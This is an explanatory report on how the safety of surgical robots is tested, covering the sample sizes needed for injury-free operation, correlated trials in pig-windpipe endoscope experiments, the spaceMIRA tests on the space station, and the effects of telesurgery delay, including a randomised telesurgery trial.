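If surgeons cause an injury in 0.3% of operations, a robot would need about 1,000 operations in a row without an injury to show, at 95% confidence, that it was no worse. The number of operations needed depends on the kind of harm. The table adds rates from a review, *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, and from a Swedish registry that Mirzaei, Bergenfeldt and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Incidence, Risk Factors, and Time Trends for Bile Leakage After Cholecystectomy*.

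| Harm | Rate with human surgeons | Operations needed without one | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major bile duct injury, planned keyhole surgery | 0.1% | about 3,000 | *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* |
| Injury needing surgical repair, ordinary keyhole surgery | 0.23% | about 1,300 | Mullens and colleagues |
| Bile duct injury, varying definitions | 0.28% | about 1,070 | Burns and colleagues |
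| Injury needing surgical repair, teleoperated robot | 0.72% | about 415 | Mullens and colleagues |
| Bile leak within 30 days | 1.14% | about 260 | Mirzaei and colleagues |

A developer could choose the teleoperated robot as the benchmark and finish testing after 415 operations, but then the new robot might injure three times as many patients as ordinary keyhole surgery does.

Even a plan for 1,000 operations is optimistic, because it assumes that none of them causes an injury. A robot exactly as safe as a surgeon with a 0.3% injury rate would complete 1,000 operations without an injury only 5% of the time. A robot with a tenth of that rate would do so 74% of the time. With one injury, the developer would need about 1,580 operations in total to support the same claim, and with two, about 2,100.

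The trials would also have to include the full variety of ordinary patients and follow them long enough to find injuries. SRT-H's developers left out organs with unusual anatomy. In one study that Burns and colleagues cite, unusual bile duct anatomy multiplied the odds of injury by about 17, though the estimate is imprecise (interval 3 to 84). Leaving out such patients could remove much of the risk from the test.

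### Seven attempts on one windpipe

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Repeated attempts on one organ are not independent, because the organ has the same width, curves and surface each time. If that organ happens to suit the robot, all the attempts are likely to succeed.

Experiments reported in October 2026 in *EndoRSI* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues) show how misleading this can be. The team tested policies that steer a motorised endoscope from one end of a pig's windpipe to the other. An AI coding agent had revised the main policy between rounds of tests on a silicone phantom, partly by using the policy's failed attempts as examples of when to stop moving forward. The team then froze the fourth version, Gen4, and tried it seven times on each of six windpipes from a meat vendor, three in the first experiment and three in a later repeat.

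| Control of the endoscope | First three windpipes | Next three windpipes |
|---|---|---|
| Gen4 | 21 of 21 | 16 of 21 (6, 5 and 5 of 7) |
| Policy that learned only from its own successes | 11 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| Gen1, the first version | 9 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Conventional image-guided controller | 9 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Experienced operator | not tested | 21 of 21 |
| Novice operator | not tested | 21 of 21 |

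If the first 21 attempts had been independent, they would have shown with 95% confidence that Gen4's success rate was above 87%. In the second group, it was 76%. A policy with a true success rate of 76% would have only about a 1 in 300 chance of succeeding in all 21 attempts if they were independent, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop. The other three policies in the first group also did worse in the second, which suggests that the new windpipes were harder. But Ng and colleagues had also changed the order of testing, so the windpipes may not account for the whole drop.

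Statisticians allow for this by estimating how many independent trials a set of repeated attempts is worth. N attempts, with m on each organ and a correlation ρ between attempts on the same organ, are worth roughly N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent trials. Gen4's first 21 attempts would be worth anywhere from 21 trials, if ρ is 0, to three, one per windpipe, if ρ is 1. If ρ were 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, they would be worth between nine and ten, and the limit would fall from 87% to about 73%, which is compatible with the later result. Ng and colleagues treat the six windpipes as the independent units and the seven attempts on each as technical repeats.

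Repeated attempts are more useful for comparing policies, because each policy is tested on the same organ. Gen4 did better than the other policies on all six windpipes. If the four policies tested on every windpipe had been equally good, the chance of a particular one doing best all six times would be at most about 1 in 4,000. In the first group, Gen4 was tested first on each fresh windpipe, so wear from earlier attempts could have worsened the other policies' results. In the second group, the team alternated between policies, and Gen4 still did best.

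The novice human operator had received only a demonstration and an introduction to the set-up, but guided the endoscope through every time. The windpipes were therefore passable, so the organs alone do not explain Gen4's five failures. The experiment had only one operator at each level of experience, so it cannot show how well people in general would do.

The tests on SRT-H's eight gallbladders and the four rabbits avoid the problem of repeated attempts, since each organ or animal supplied one result. But results within each test still shared other conditions. For example, the rabbit team did all four operations on one day, so a fault that depended on that day's calibration or lighting could have affected every animal or none. For the same reason, 1,000 operations at one hospital would be weaker evidence than 1,000 spread across 50 hospitals.

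### What counts as a success?

The same robot's success rate can also change with the test conditions. Wang and colleagues tested their best thread-handling policy in two settings. In the controlled test, a person held the thread still and the robot had to grip it without help. It succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts, or 75%. In the live trial, a surgeon sewed a wound in a silicone pad while the robot followed the thread. The surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as with a human assistant, provided this did not interrupt the work. With this help allowed, the robot succeeded on 23 of 25 stitches, or 92%.

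Wang and colleagues also scored the live trial in rounds of five stitches. A round succeeded only if the robot followed all five stitches without forcing the surgeon to stop. Three of the five rounds (60%) succeeded. The other two failed on the fifth stitch, when the gripper approached so far off target that the surgeon had to let go of an instrument to correct it.

The controlled test measures the robot alone, while the live trial measures the robot and surgeon together. Either can be the right measure, but a developer who reports 92% as the robot's own reliability credits the robot with the surgeon's corrections. The samples are also small, so even if every stitch is treated as independent, the 95% intervals are wide, at 51% to 91% for the controlled test, 74% to 99% for the stitches and 15% to 95% for the rounds.

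Researchers also have to decide which runs to count. Before the first windpipe tests, Ng and colleagues checked the robot's movement twice, and both checks ended in an emergency stop. They left these out because they were not part of the planned experiment. That is reasonable if the plan was clear beforehand, but leaving out two failures can matter a great deal when the reported score is 21 out of 21.

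### Can fewer trials be enough?

One way developers can learn more from each trial is to count milder harms too, and weight each by its severity. Bile leaks are about five times as common as injuries needing surgical repair, so a test can set a useful upper limit on the rate of leaks with about 260 operations instead of 1,300. This works only if milder harms rise and fall with severe ones, which they may not. Mullens and colleagues found that, among patients of similar risk, those who had surgery with a teleoperated robot had no more complications overall than those who had ordinary keyhole surgery, but about three times as many bile duct injuries.

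Testers can also deliberately choose difficult cases. If 10% of patients carried all the risk, an overall injury rate of 0.3% would mean a rate of 3% among those patients, and about 100 injury-free operations on them would be enough. This works only if testers know which cases are hard for this robot and the other cases are almost free of risk. In Mullens and colleagues' data on ordinary keyhole surgery, the third of patients with the highest predicted risk accounted for only about half of the injuries, so a test restricted to them would miss much of the risk.

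Results from deliberately chosen test cases need adjusting to describe ordinary use. Kim's simulated industrial arm succeeded in a third of attempts spread across all conditions, but in 63.9% of attempts concentrated near the boundary between success and failure. Neither figure predicts performance in a factory unless engineers know how often each condition occurs there. They need the same information to predict performance from failures found by an automated search.

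Bayesian statistics is a third way to reduce the number of trials needed. It combines the trial results with a prior, a description of how likely each failure rate seemed beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for using real knowledge in the prior when nobody has yet seen a failure. Priors meant to express ignorance can give different results. After eight successes, one standard choice gives an expected failure rate of 10% and another gives 5.6%. Winkler and colleagues also warn that a deliberately cautious limit on the failure rate can lead to bad decisions when people use it in later calculations.

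For a surgical robot, the knowledge could come from simulation. If simulated operations provided as much evidence as 700 real ones, another 300 real operations without an injury would complete the 1,000. But simulated operations should count this way only if the robot fails in simulation when it would fail in reality. The learned model that failed all of Kim's scenarios would have been credited with many successful operations in the simulator it was trained for, although those successes would not have shown that it was safe. Developers would need paired results from simulation and real tissue to decide how much each simulated operation should count, and existing comparisons are too small to do this for rare injuries.

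Staged release spreads the trials over time, beginning with a few closely watched patients. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, argue that an early study can accept a lower level of confidence because a mistake would lead to another study rather than to widespread use. Their example is a treatment to protect against hearing loss during chemotherapy, which affects up to 31% of patients. If none of seven treated patients lost hearing, researchers could be 90% confident that the rate with treatment was below 31% and go on to a larger trial. By the same formula, SRT-H's eight successes give 90% confidence that its failure rate is below 25%.

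This approach assumes that someone can catch early failures before they do lasting harm, and that the robot stays the same from stage to stage. The rabbit team retrained its policy from scratch before the live operations, so the earlier runs on a dead rabbit cannot simply be added to the live ones. Frequent checks also cause false alarms. *Half of all doctors are below average* illustrates this with four hospitals, each with two operators, and four series of results per operator. If each of the 32 series had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 81%, so a hospital network that suspended a robot after every alarm would probably suspend a good one.

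### Hospitals approve surgeons on fewer cases

Requiring a robot to complete 1,000 gallbladder removals without an injury may seem unfair, because no hospital requires this of a new surgeon. In the United States, ACGME's *Defined Category Minimum Numbers for General Surgery Residents and Credit Role* (2019) requires 85 operations on the gallbladder and bile ducts during training. Trinity Health Michigan's *2024-2025 Graduating Resident Class ACGME Defined Category Case Numbers* (2025) reports that one programme's graduates averaged 152 of these operations, out of 1,117 major operations of all kinds. Even if none of the 152 had caused an injury, the upper limit on a graduate's injury rate would be about 2%, seven times the rate that Burns and colleagues found.

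Experienced surgeons who start using a robot may need even fewer cases. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* cites a urological society's recommendation of at least three to five operations supervised by an experienced colleague. The European Society of Coloproctology's guideline on training in robotic colorectal surgery (2024) notes that many hospitals use the number of such operations as a substitute for measuring skill, and that no data link the approval process to patients' outcomes.

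The comparison is fair as arithmetic, but it leaves out prior evidence about surgeons. Teachers watch a trainee for years, and injury rates are known for thousands of earlier surgeons with similar training. Supervision during training also seems to work. Burns and colleagues cite an American registry in which operations with trainees had 44% fewer bile duct injuries than those without, although hospitals may give trainees easier patients. A new learned policy has no comparable record, and one policy's success is weak evidence about another trained on different recordings.

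Injuries can also become more common when experienced surgeons adopt a new method after little practice. According to *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives*, bile duct injuries occurred in fewer than 0.2% of open gallbladder operations. In the early 1990s, when most surgeons learned the keyhole method in courses of one to three days, reported rates rose to between 0.5% and 1.5%.

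Something similar may have happened with teleoperated robots. Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, studied 4,443 American surgeons and estimated that a surgeon would need 300 to 450 robotic gallbladder removals to match the injury rate of ordinary keyhole surgery. The upper end of the curve is uncertain because few of the surgeons had long experience, and 87% had done fewer than ten robotic removals. Still, the results give little support for approving a surgeon or a machine after a handful of operations.

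Every copy of a policy has the same faults, whereas a surgeon's mistakes affect only that surgeon's patients. Hospitals can pool the results from all the copies, so a widely used robot could complete 1,000 operations quickly, but a fault could harm many patients just as quickly. American surgeons remove about 800,000 gallbladders a year. An injury rate of 0.28% would mean about 2,200 injured patients. If a policy with a 1% injury rate were used in all of those operations, it would injure 8,000.

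## How are surgical robots tested in space?

Bashir, Murtada and colleagues (2025) note in *Surgery in space* that no human has had surgery during a spaceflight, so developers could not show that a spacecraft's surgical robot is safe by running 1,000 operations in space. Engineers have instead tested robots on Earth, in places that resemble a spacecraft in one or two respects, and in 2024 they tested one in orbit.

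### Why a crew might need surgery

Astronauts who become seriously ill on the International Space Station (ISS) return to Earth. NASA carried out the first reported medical evacuation from the station in early 2026, according to *Surgery for interplanetary space missions* (Khanna, Li and colleagues, 2026). A crew near Mars would not have this option, because the return journey would take about nine months.

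NASA lists the 100 medical conditions most likely to occur on a mission, 27 of which may require surgery. Khanna and colleagues cite simulations of four-person missions to Mars, in which the chance of an illness or injury that would justify immediate evacuation if it happened on the ISS was 29.4% on a mission of standard length and 6.3% on a faster one. The estimated chances of a crew member dying were 1.58% and 0.57%, respectively. These estimates are probably too low because they do not account for the crew being unable to evacuate. On the faster mission, the main surgical reasons for evacuation were kidney stones and dental abscesses, and the main surgical causes of death were stroke and appendicitis. A keyhole robot would be useful for treating appendicitis but not dental abscesses.

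### What weightlessness changes

In weightlessness, surface tension holds blood in domes over the wound and against nearby tissue, though blood from a cut artery can break up into a stream of droplets. In animal experiments on aircraft, this made bleeding easier to manage than surgeons had feared, but blood sometimes spread over the organs in a sheet and hid them. In keyhole surgery, the body wall keeps most of the fluid out of the cabin. For open wounds, engineers have built a clear dome that washes the wound with circulating saline, and they have tested it with simulated bleeding on a suborbital flight.

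Pantalone, Faini and colleagues (2021) report in *Robot-assisted surgery in space* that organs move as well, with the liver and spleen shifting towards the head. In keyhole operations on pigs, the elastic membrane that anchors the bowel pulled it away from the front of the abdomen, which gave the surgeon a clear view. But in another experiment on pigs, the bowel rose towards the front, and the researchers judged it unsafe to puncture the abdomen to wash it out. For a policy trained on Earth, both blood and organs would therefore be in unfamiliar places, and surgical policies have failed under much smaller distribution shifts.

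The crew must also anchor the patient, the operator and every instrument, since anyone who pushes on tissue drifts backwards. The evidence on how weightlessness affects surgical skill is mixed. Khanna and colleagues conclude that it has little effect once everything is anchored, but they also cite a study in which 20 surgeons completed fewer keyhole exercises in weightlessness than on the ground. *Individual predictors of sensorimotor adaptability* describes another in which surgeons put more force on the instrument handles and tied worse knots. Astronauts who operated on rodents aboard the space shuttle noticed no loss of dexterity, but took longer because they had to keep supplies and instruments from floating away.

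A surgical robot also has to be light enough for the spacecraft. Michael Barratt, a NASA astronaut and physician, told a 2018 expert meeting that the space station's medical supplies weighed 60 to 80 pounds (27 to 36 kg) (Pantalos, Broderick and colleagues, 2018, *Minimally Invasive Expeditionary Surgical Care Using Human-Inspired Robots*). Ordinary surgical robots weigh a couple of thousand pounds. The limit partly reflects priorities, since the station also carried an exercise machine of more than 1,000 pounds. Heat is another constraint because warm air does not rise in weightlessness. Motors and the electric current used for cutting can overheat the robot or the patient unless fans or metal parts carry the heat away.

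### Tests under the sea and on falling aircraft

Between 2004 and 2007, NASA tested three surgical robots in Aquarius, an undersea laboratory about 18 metres down. Aquarius reproduces the isolation and cramped quarters of a spacecraft, but gravity inside it is normal.

On the 2006 mission, the crew assembled the M7, a robot made by the research organisation SRI International, and surgeons on land used it to stitch. *First Zero-Gravity Surgical Robot Demonstration* describes a doctor in Canada closing a simulated wound from 1,300 miles (2,100 km) away. The team added delays of up to 3 seconds to imitate a link to the Moon. Stitching was still possible, but tying a single knot took ten minutes.

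The 2007 mission tested a way to limit the effect of the delay. A surgeon steered an ultrasound probe over a simulated blood vessel and picked the target on the screen. The M7 then inserted the needle by itself, so the delay slowed the surgeon's choice of target but not the needle's movement. *Evaluation of Teleoperated Surgical Robots in an Enclosed Undersea Environment* (Doarn, Anvari and colleagues, 2009) describes this as the world's first semi-autonomous medical task under a person's supervision.

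Doarn and colleagues describe the undersea tests as successful. But Barratt told the 2018 meeting that a proven robot had failed on one undersea mission, so the team did not meet its scientific objectives.

A pilot can produce real weightlessness near the ground by flying an aircraft in a series of arcs, with everyone on board floating near the top of each one. SpaceNews' *First Telesurgery Experiment to be Conducted in Weightless Environment* reports that the M7's September 2007 tests were planned as four flights of 40 arcs each, with 18 to 25 seconds of weightlessness per arc. That adds up to about an hour at most, and each period is too short for almost any surgical task.

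Between the aircraft's weightless arcs, the crew's weight returns and the surgeon's hands sink on the controls, accidentally moving the robot. In *Acceleration compensation for vehicle based telesurgery on earth or in space*, King, Low and colleagues (2008) measured the aircraft's acceleration and used it to rebalance and damp the controls. Surgeons and astronauts found the robot easier to use with this correction. Khanna and colleagues add that the correction helped while gravity was changing but not during steady weightlessness, so it would be more useful in an ambulance or during a rocket burn than in orbit.

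In April 2014, engineers from the University of Nebraska flew miniature robots on a similar aircraft. The university's medical centre, UNMC (2014), reported that a surgeon practised with one on board. *Design and Assembly of Parabolic Flight Payload* (Lackas, 2014) describes the equipment and a task in which the robot stretches material with one arm and cuts it with the other. The Nebraska group used the same kind of task in orbit ten years later.

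### spaceMIRA on the space station

MIRA is a keyhole surgery robot from Virtual Incision, a company that grew out of the Nebraska research. Most surgical robots stand beside the patient and reach in with long instruments, but MIRA goes into the abdomen through one incision. It is a thin cylinder with two small arms at the end and a camera between them. The space version, spaceMIRA, weighs about two pounds (0.9 kg). Shane Farritor, the engineer who led its development, says in NASA's *Robotic Surgery in Space* (2024) that the main change was a shorter middle section, the part that normally passes through the patient's abdominal wall.

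The experiment's four aims were to show that a miniature robot could carry out simulated surgical tasks in weightlessness, measure how weightlessness changed its forces, torques and accuracy, find out how the signal delay affected surgeons, and compare the results with tests on the ground as a guide for longer missions. On Earth, a robot's motors hold up the weight of its arms. Software tuned to correct for that weight would make the motors push too hard in orbit, which could change the robot's accuracy.

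The robot reached the station in early February 2024 in a locker the size of a microwave oven. *Surgical robot passes space test with flying colors* (Reed, 2024) describes the target as ten rubber bands stretched across metal panels to the left, right and front of the robot. The operator had to grasp a band with the left arm, pull it taut and cut it with scissors on the right arm. Each band had room for one cut at the front and one at the back, for 20 cuts in all. Operators had to avoid cutting a band into loose pieces, because floating debris could endanger the station.

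The astronaut Loral O'Hara unpacked the robot, connected power and data, and switched it on. The robot then cut bands by itself, following a path that engineers had programmed. The team ran this test first so it would have some results even if the link to Earth failed. Autonomy also saved the station's bandwidth and the astronauts' time, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers article *Mechanical Engineers Prepare MIRA for the Next Frontier*.

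On 10 February, six surgeons took turns at a console in Lincoln, Nebraska. Reed puts the delay at between two-thirds and three-quarters of a second. Ted Voloyiannis, one of the surgeons, told NASA that it varied from about 0.65 to 0.85 seconds. At the shorter delay the robot felt almost normal, but at the longer one he had to make a small movement and wait to see the result before making the next. He also had trouble judging depth, so he watched the instrument's shadow on the band, since the shadow narrowed as the instrument came closer.

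The engineers tried scaling down the surgeons' movements by different amounts. Suppose a surgeon's hand moves at 50 mm per second and the video is delayed by 0.75 seconds. Without scaling, the instrument travels 37.5 mm before the surgeon sees where it has gone. If the robot moves 1 mm for every 5 mm of hand movement, the instrument travels only 7.5 mm in that time, but the operation is slower.

Farritor told NASA that all six surgeons completed their tasks. Five did two or three each and the sixth did a few more, for a total of roughly 15. Even if every task counted as an independent trial, 15 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of 18%. The group was also unusually experienced. Michael Jobst, who went first, had taken part in 15 earlier procedures with MIRA, and Dmitry Oleynikov, who also took a turn, co-founded the company.

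The Nebraska team performed the same tasks on the ground and compared the robot's precision and dexterity there with its performance in space. Khanna and colleagues wrote in a March 2026 review that the formal results of this comparison were still awaited. Task completion is a much coarser measure than force or accuracy, because a rubber band counts as cut whether the scissors close 1 mm or 5 mm from the intended line.

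"We weren't actually doing surgery," Farritor said. The robot cut rubber bands, which do not bleed, tear or slide behind one another, and touching the wrong one with the scissors did no harm. It worked in a rigid locker, whereas a patient's abdomen moves with each breath. Its instruments also lacked the electric current that MIRA uses on Earth to seal blood vessels. *Robots in Space?* (Leonida, 2024) reports Jobst's warning that even a split-second delay matters when a patient is bleeding.

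The experiment included only the simplest kind of autonomous movement. The robot followed a fixed path to bands whose positions engineers already knew, much as a bone-milling robot follows a plan. It did not use a learned policy or have to decide what to cut, so its success is only weak evidence that robots like SRT-H would work in orbit.

### How far away can a surgeon be?

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. The ISS orbits only about 400 km up, so a signal sent straight there and back would take less than 3 milliseconds. The surgeons waited about 250 times as long, mainly because NASA sends the station's data through relay satellites some 36,000 km above the Earth. A command travels about 71,000 km, up to a satellite and down to the station, and the picture returns the same way, which takes 0.47 seconds in total. Computers, video processing and ground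 networks presumably added the rest of the delay.

For the Moon and Mars, the delay depends far more on distance than on equipment. The table gives the minimum time between a surgeon's command and the first sight of its result. It also shows how much waiting this would add to tying a hypothetical knot that takes 40 small movements, with a wait after each, and how much blood a patient would lose before the surgeon's response arrived if a wound bled at 100 ml a minute.

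| Robot's location | Distance one way | Round-trip delay | Waiting time for the knot | Blood lost before a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISS, by relay satellite | 71,000 km | 0.47 s | 19 s | 1 ml |
| Moon | 384,400 km | 2.56 s | 1.7 min | 4 ml |
| Mars at its nearest | 56.3 million km | 6.3 min | 4.2 hours | 630 ml |
| Mars at its farthest | 402.3 million km | 44.7 min | 30 hours | 4.5 litres |

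An adult has about 5 litres of blood. The Mars distances come from Pantalone and colleagues, who give one-way delays of 4 and 24 minutes. Their distances imply slightly shorter delays of 3.1 and 22.4 minutes.

Surgeons start to perform worse when the delay passes roughly a quarter of a second, and spaceMIRA's delay was already longer than that. Pantalone and colleagues put the limit for telesurgery at about 2 seconds, and only with a display that predicts where the instruments will be when the command arrives. The signal delay to the Moon is just over that limit, and processing time would probably bring the total to about 3 seconds, the longest delay the undersea team tried.

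People disagree about whether telesurgery from Earth could work on the Moon. Bill Nelson, then head of NASA, suggested that spaceMIRA's success might extend there (Howell, 2024, *Astronauts celebrate success of 1st surgery robot on ISS*). Khanna and colleagues say that telesurgery from Earth will remain impossible anywhere beyond the ISS. That is too strong for the Moon, since surgeons did tie knots at a lunar delay. But each knot took ten minutes, so they could manage only slow work on tissue that stays still. They might be able to drain an abscess, but they could not control a bleeding artery. Barratt also doubted teleoperation on the Moon, because crews sometimes lose contact with mission control without warning.

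Supervised autonomy could make remote surgery on the Moon much more practical. The robot would carry out each step by itself, then wait for a surgeon on Earth to approve the next. An operation with 17 steps, like SRT-H's, would need 17 waits instead of hundreds. Those waits would add about 44 seconds in total on the Moon, but between 1.8 and 12.7 hours on Mars. A surgeon on Earth also couldn't stop a bad cut on Mars, because the cut would be over before the picture reached Earth.

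Near Mars, then, the robot or someone on board has to make the decisions during the operation. An astronaut could control the robot from a console with no noticeable delay, but is unlikely to be a surgeon. Medical officers on the ISS get 40 hours of training before a flight, according to Khanna and colleagues. Surgeons on Earth could advise before the operation and between its stages.

### What role should the robot have?

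Barratt wanted the robot to assist a trained crew member with simple tasks, and a backup method for each task in case the robot failed. Crews have had to deal with faults in other space robots. The ISS's arm moved without a command several times during one expedition, and the space shuttle's arm once froze with an astronaut attached to the end.

Khanna and colleagues have a more ambitious goal: a robot that can work at any level of autonomy from 1 to 4. However, they think robots capable of independent decisions are unlikely in the near future. The space environment makes the goal harder to reach. Bashir and colleagues point out that no study has compared an autonomous system with a surgeon in conditions like those of deep space.

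Barratt's caution about equipment and Khanna and colleagues' design both favour a robot that is useful every day, since one that only performs surgery might never be used. The ISS had a humanoid robot, Robonaut 2, from 2011 to 2018. On Earth, a surgeon wearing virtual-reality goggles used it to take ultrasound images and guide a breathing tube, but its large hands got in the way. Surgeons have also teleoperated humanoids to remove pigs' gallbladders, and Cockerill (2026), in *World First*, raises the possibility of using humanoids in space.

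NASA is also testing learned software for this broader role. In October 2026, *NASA, Google test AI-powered medical robot for deep space missions* (Dille, 2026) described a proof-of-concept system that could help astronauts with medical needs and routine chores on the way to the Moon and Mars. It takes simple spoken instructions, and its makers intend it not to replace human decisions. *Google and NASA build AI medical robot for Mars missions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a success rate of 85%. If each step succeeded independently at that rate, five steps in a row would all succeed about 44% of the time.

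## How is surgery at a distance tested on Earth, and what if the link fails?

On Earth, a signal can travel to an operating room thousands of kilometres away and back in a fraction of a second. In telesurgery, surgeons already use remotely controlled robots to treat patients in other cities and countries. These operations also test what happens when the surgeon loses contact with the robot, a problem that would also affect a surgeon supervising an autonomous robot from a distance.

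### From the surgeon's hand to the screen

Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, describe a typical system, in which a signal makes this journey:

1. Sensors in the hand controls measure the surgeon's movement, and the console sends out a position command 1,000 times a second.
2. The network carries the commands to the robot at the bedside.
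3. The robot's motors move the instrument.
4. The endoscope films the result, and an encoder compresses the video.
5. The network carries the video back, a decoder unpacks it, and the surgeon sees the movement on the screen.

The network is often a small part of the total delay in remote surgery. For an operation within one country, Nankaku and colleagues allow about 20 milliseconds for the network in both directions and 50 for encoding and decoding. The motors can add up to about 100 more. In *Impact of the suboptimal communication network environment on telerobotic surgery performance*, researchers linked two hospitals 150 km apart. A signal took 4 milliseconds to travel there and back, but the video took 92 to get from the camera to the monitor. The humanoid robot that removed pigs' gallbladders had a delay of 156 milliseconds in bench tests.

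Published latencies often cover different parts of this journey. According to *Telemedicine and 5G Technologies*, the standard method is the "ping" command, which times a small data packet's trip to the other computer and back. This leaves out the video processing and the motors. *Feasibility and Initial Outcomes of Telesurgery in Urology* lists a total latency of 171 milliseconds for six operations over about 3,000 km with a Chinese robot, the MP1000. A later trial of the same model reported 47.5 milliseconds over 2,800 km, but that figure covers only the network. The two projects also used different kinds of network, so the robot may not have become any more responsive.

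Networks send data in packets. Some packets take longer to arrive than others, a variation called jitter, and some never arrive. Losing one command matters little if the next arrives a millisecond later, but losing video packets can freeze or smear the picture. *SURGNET* (Natarajan and Ganz, 2009) combined a buffer with prediction software. The buffer holds packets briefly and releases them at regular intervals, which replaces jitter with a slightly longer but steadier delay. The software fills in missing packets based on recent ones. In tests on a simulated patient, the combination improved performance even when many packets were lost.

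A link can also have too little capacity. In the 150 km experiment, the researchers reduced the capacity from 1,000 megabits per second to 3 while 13 surgical residents stitched. The robot's signals averaged 5.2 megabits per second, so the 3-megabit link could not carry them all, yet the average round trip took 4 milliseconds at both capacities. A test that recorded only delay would have missed the shortage. *Expert Consensus‐Based Technical Guidelines for Remote Robotic‐Assisted Surgery and Procedures* therefore calls for the network to report jitter and packet loss to the robot regularly. The permitted amounts depend on the type of operation.

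### The 2001 transatlantic operation

In September 2001, the French surgeon Jacques Marescaux operated from New York to remove the gallbladder of a woman in Strasbourg, more than 6,000 km away. He used a ZEUS robot and a private fibre-optic line. *Remote Robotic Technology in Minimally Invasive Spinal Surgery* reports a total delay of 155 milliseconds, an operating time of 54 minutes and no complications. The same review describes 21 later operations between two Canadian hospitals, with delays of 135 to 140 milliseconds and no major complications during surgery.

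Few hospitals followed, largely because private lines and robots were expensive and ordinary connections were unreliable. Cheaper robots and faster public networks have revived interest since about 2020.

### How much delay is too much?

A surgeon working with a delay sees where the instrument was a moment earlier. With a short delay, the surgeon still reaches the target in one smooth movement. With a longer one, the instrument overshoots before the surgeon sees it arrive, the correction overshoots too, and the tip swings back and forth. *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* suggests that this could explain why estimates of the acceptable delay vary so much.

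Most early experiments used stationary targets. Organs move with breathing, so Nankaku and colleagues put their targets on a platform that moved 12 times a minute with an amplitude of 1 cm. Thirty-four people, from medical students to five senior surgeons who had performed robotic surgery, did four exercises at fixed delays.

| Exercise | No delay | 70 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
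| Put forceps into nine numbered holes | 18.8 s | 23.3 s | 23.9 s | 27.9 s |
| Pick up a rope at its marks with both hands | 39.6 s | 44.9 s | 47.5 s | 53.8 s |
| Move five sticks with one hand | 27.2 s | 32.1 s | 34.1 s | 42.3 s |
| Pass six rings from one hand to the other | 40.7 s | 47.0 s | 51.2 s | 58.7 s |

With a delay of 150 milliseconds, participants took 36% to 56% longer than with no delay. Mistakes rose steeply only between 200 and 300 milliseconds, so participants may have avoided errors at shorter delays by slowing down. If the platform swung smoothly by 1 cm to each side, its top speed was about 12.6 mm per second. The target could then be up to 1.9 mm from where it appeared on the screen with a 150-millisecond delay, and up to 3.8 mm with a 300-millisecond delay.

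Nankaku and colleagues conclude that delays of up to 100 milliseconds may be acceptable. They found no significant difference in exercise times between 70 and 100 milliseconds, and senior surgeons at 100 milliseconds were about as fast as novices with no delay. These results are weak grounds for a safety limit. Every exercise took slightly longer at 100 milliseconds than at 70, and for a patient, the more relevant comparison is with the same senior surgeons working without a delay. All participants also faced the delays in increasing order, so practice could have hidden part of the effect, or fatigue could have exaggerated it.

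The higher limits have even less support. Nankaku and colleagues trace the 330-millisecond limit to Marescaux's operations on six pigs and the woman in Strasbourg, in which the delay averaged only 155 milliseconds. *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* describes a simulator experiment whose researchers rated delays under 200 milliseconds as ideal and 300 as suitable. The 16 participants were medical students who scored their own performance. Other laboratory studies with still targets put the limit at 200, 250, 300 or 500 milliseconds.

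Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026) argue in *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, a letter to a surgical journal, that claims about telesurgery go beyond the evidence. They nevertheless give similar limits, calling delays under 200 milliseconds ideal and delays of 200 to 320 milliseconds manageable in the best systems. They define latency as the time from the surgeon's command to the robot's action, whereas the student experiment measured the time until the surgeon saw the result. A system could therefore meet a 200-millisecond limit under the first definition and exceed it under the second.

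Skilled people can complete slow, planned tasks at delays of 150 to 300 milliseconds, but they take longer. The experiments do not establish how much delay is safe when controlling a bleeding artery. Nankaku and colleagues also tested constant delays, whereas delays on a real network vary.

An autonomous robot's computing time also adds to the delay. Shahid and colleagues warn that large neural networks can use up much of the time available for each movement. Running the policy on a bedside computer avoids the network delay, but a distant supervisor still sees its mistakes late.

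### The first randomised trial

*Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, January 2026) reports the first trial to assign patients at random to telesurgery or local robotic surgery. The trial involved five Chinese hospitals and patients who needed their prostate or part of a kidney removed. Every surgeon had performed more than 500 robotic operations. Dedicated lines connected Beijing with four cities 1,000 to 2,800 km away, and the average network round trip took between 20 and 48 milliseconds.

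The researchers randomised 72 patients, but nine withdrew, mostly because they did not trust Chinese-made robots or telesurgery. An operation counted as a success if it followed the planned steps with no obvious injury to a large blood vessel or nearby organ, no change of method, and no postponement caused by the equipment. For telesurgery, a switch to the local surgeon would also have counted as a failure.

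| Result | Telesurgery (32 patients) | Local surgery (31 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful operations | 32 | 30 |
| Median operating time | 151.5 min | 135 min |
| Median blood loss | 50 ml | 50 ml |
| Median hospital stay after surgery | 6 days | 5.5 days |
| Cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue | 3% | 16% |
| Serious complications | 1 | 0 |
| Surgeon's workload score (lower is better) | 29 | 48 |

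The one failure occurred in the local group, when equipment crushed a cable before the patient was anaesthetised. The patient had the operation three days later. The serious complication was a heart attack, which the researchers did not attribute directly to the surgery. The difference in cancer cells could easily be due to chance. The surgeons' lower workload scores in telesurgery are hard to explain. They knew which method they were using, so enthusiasm may have influenced their scores.

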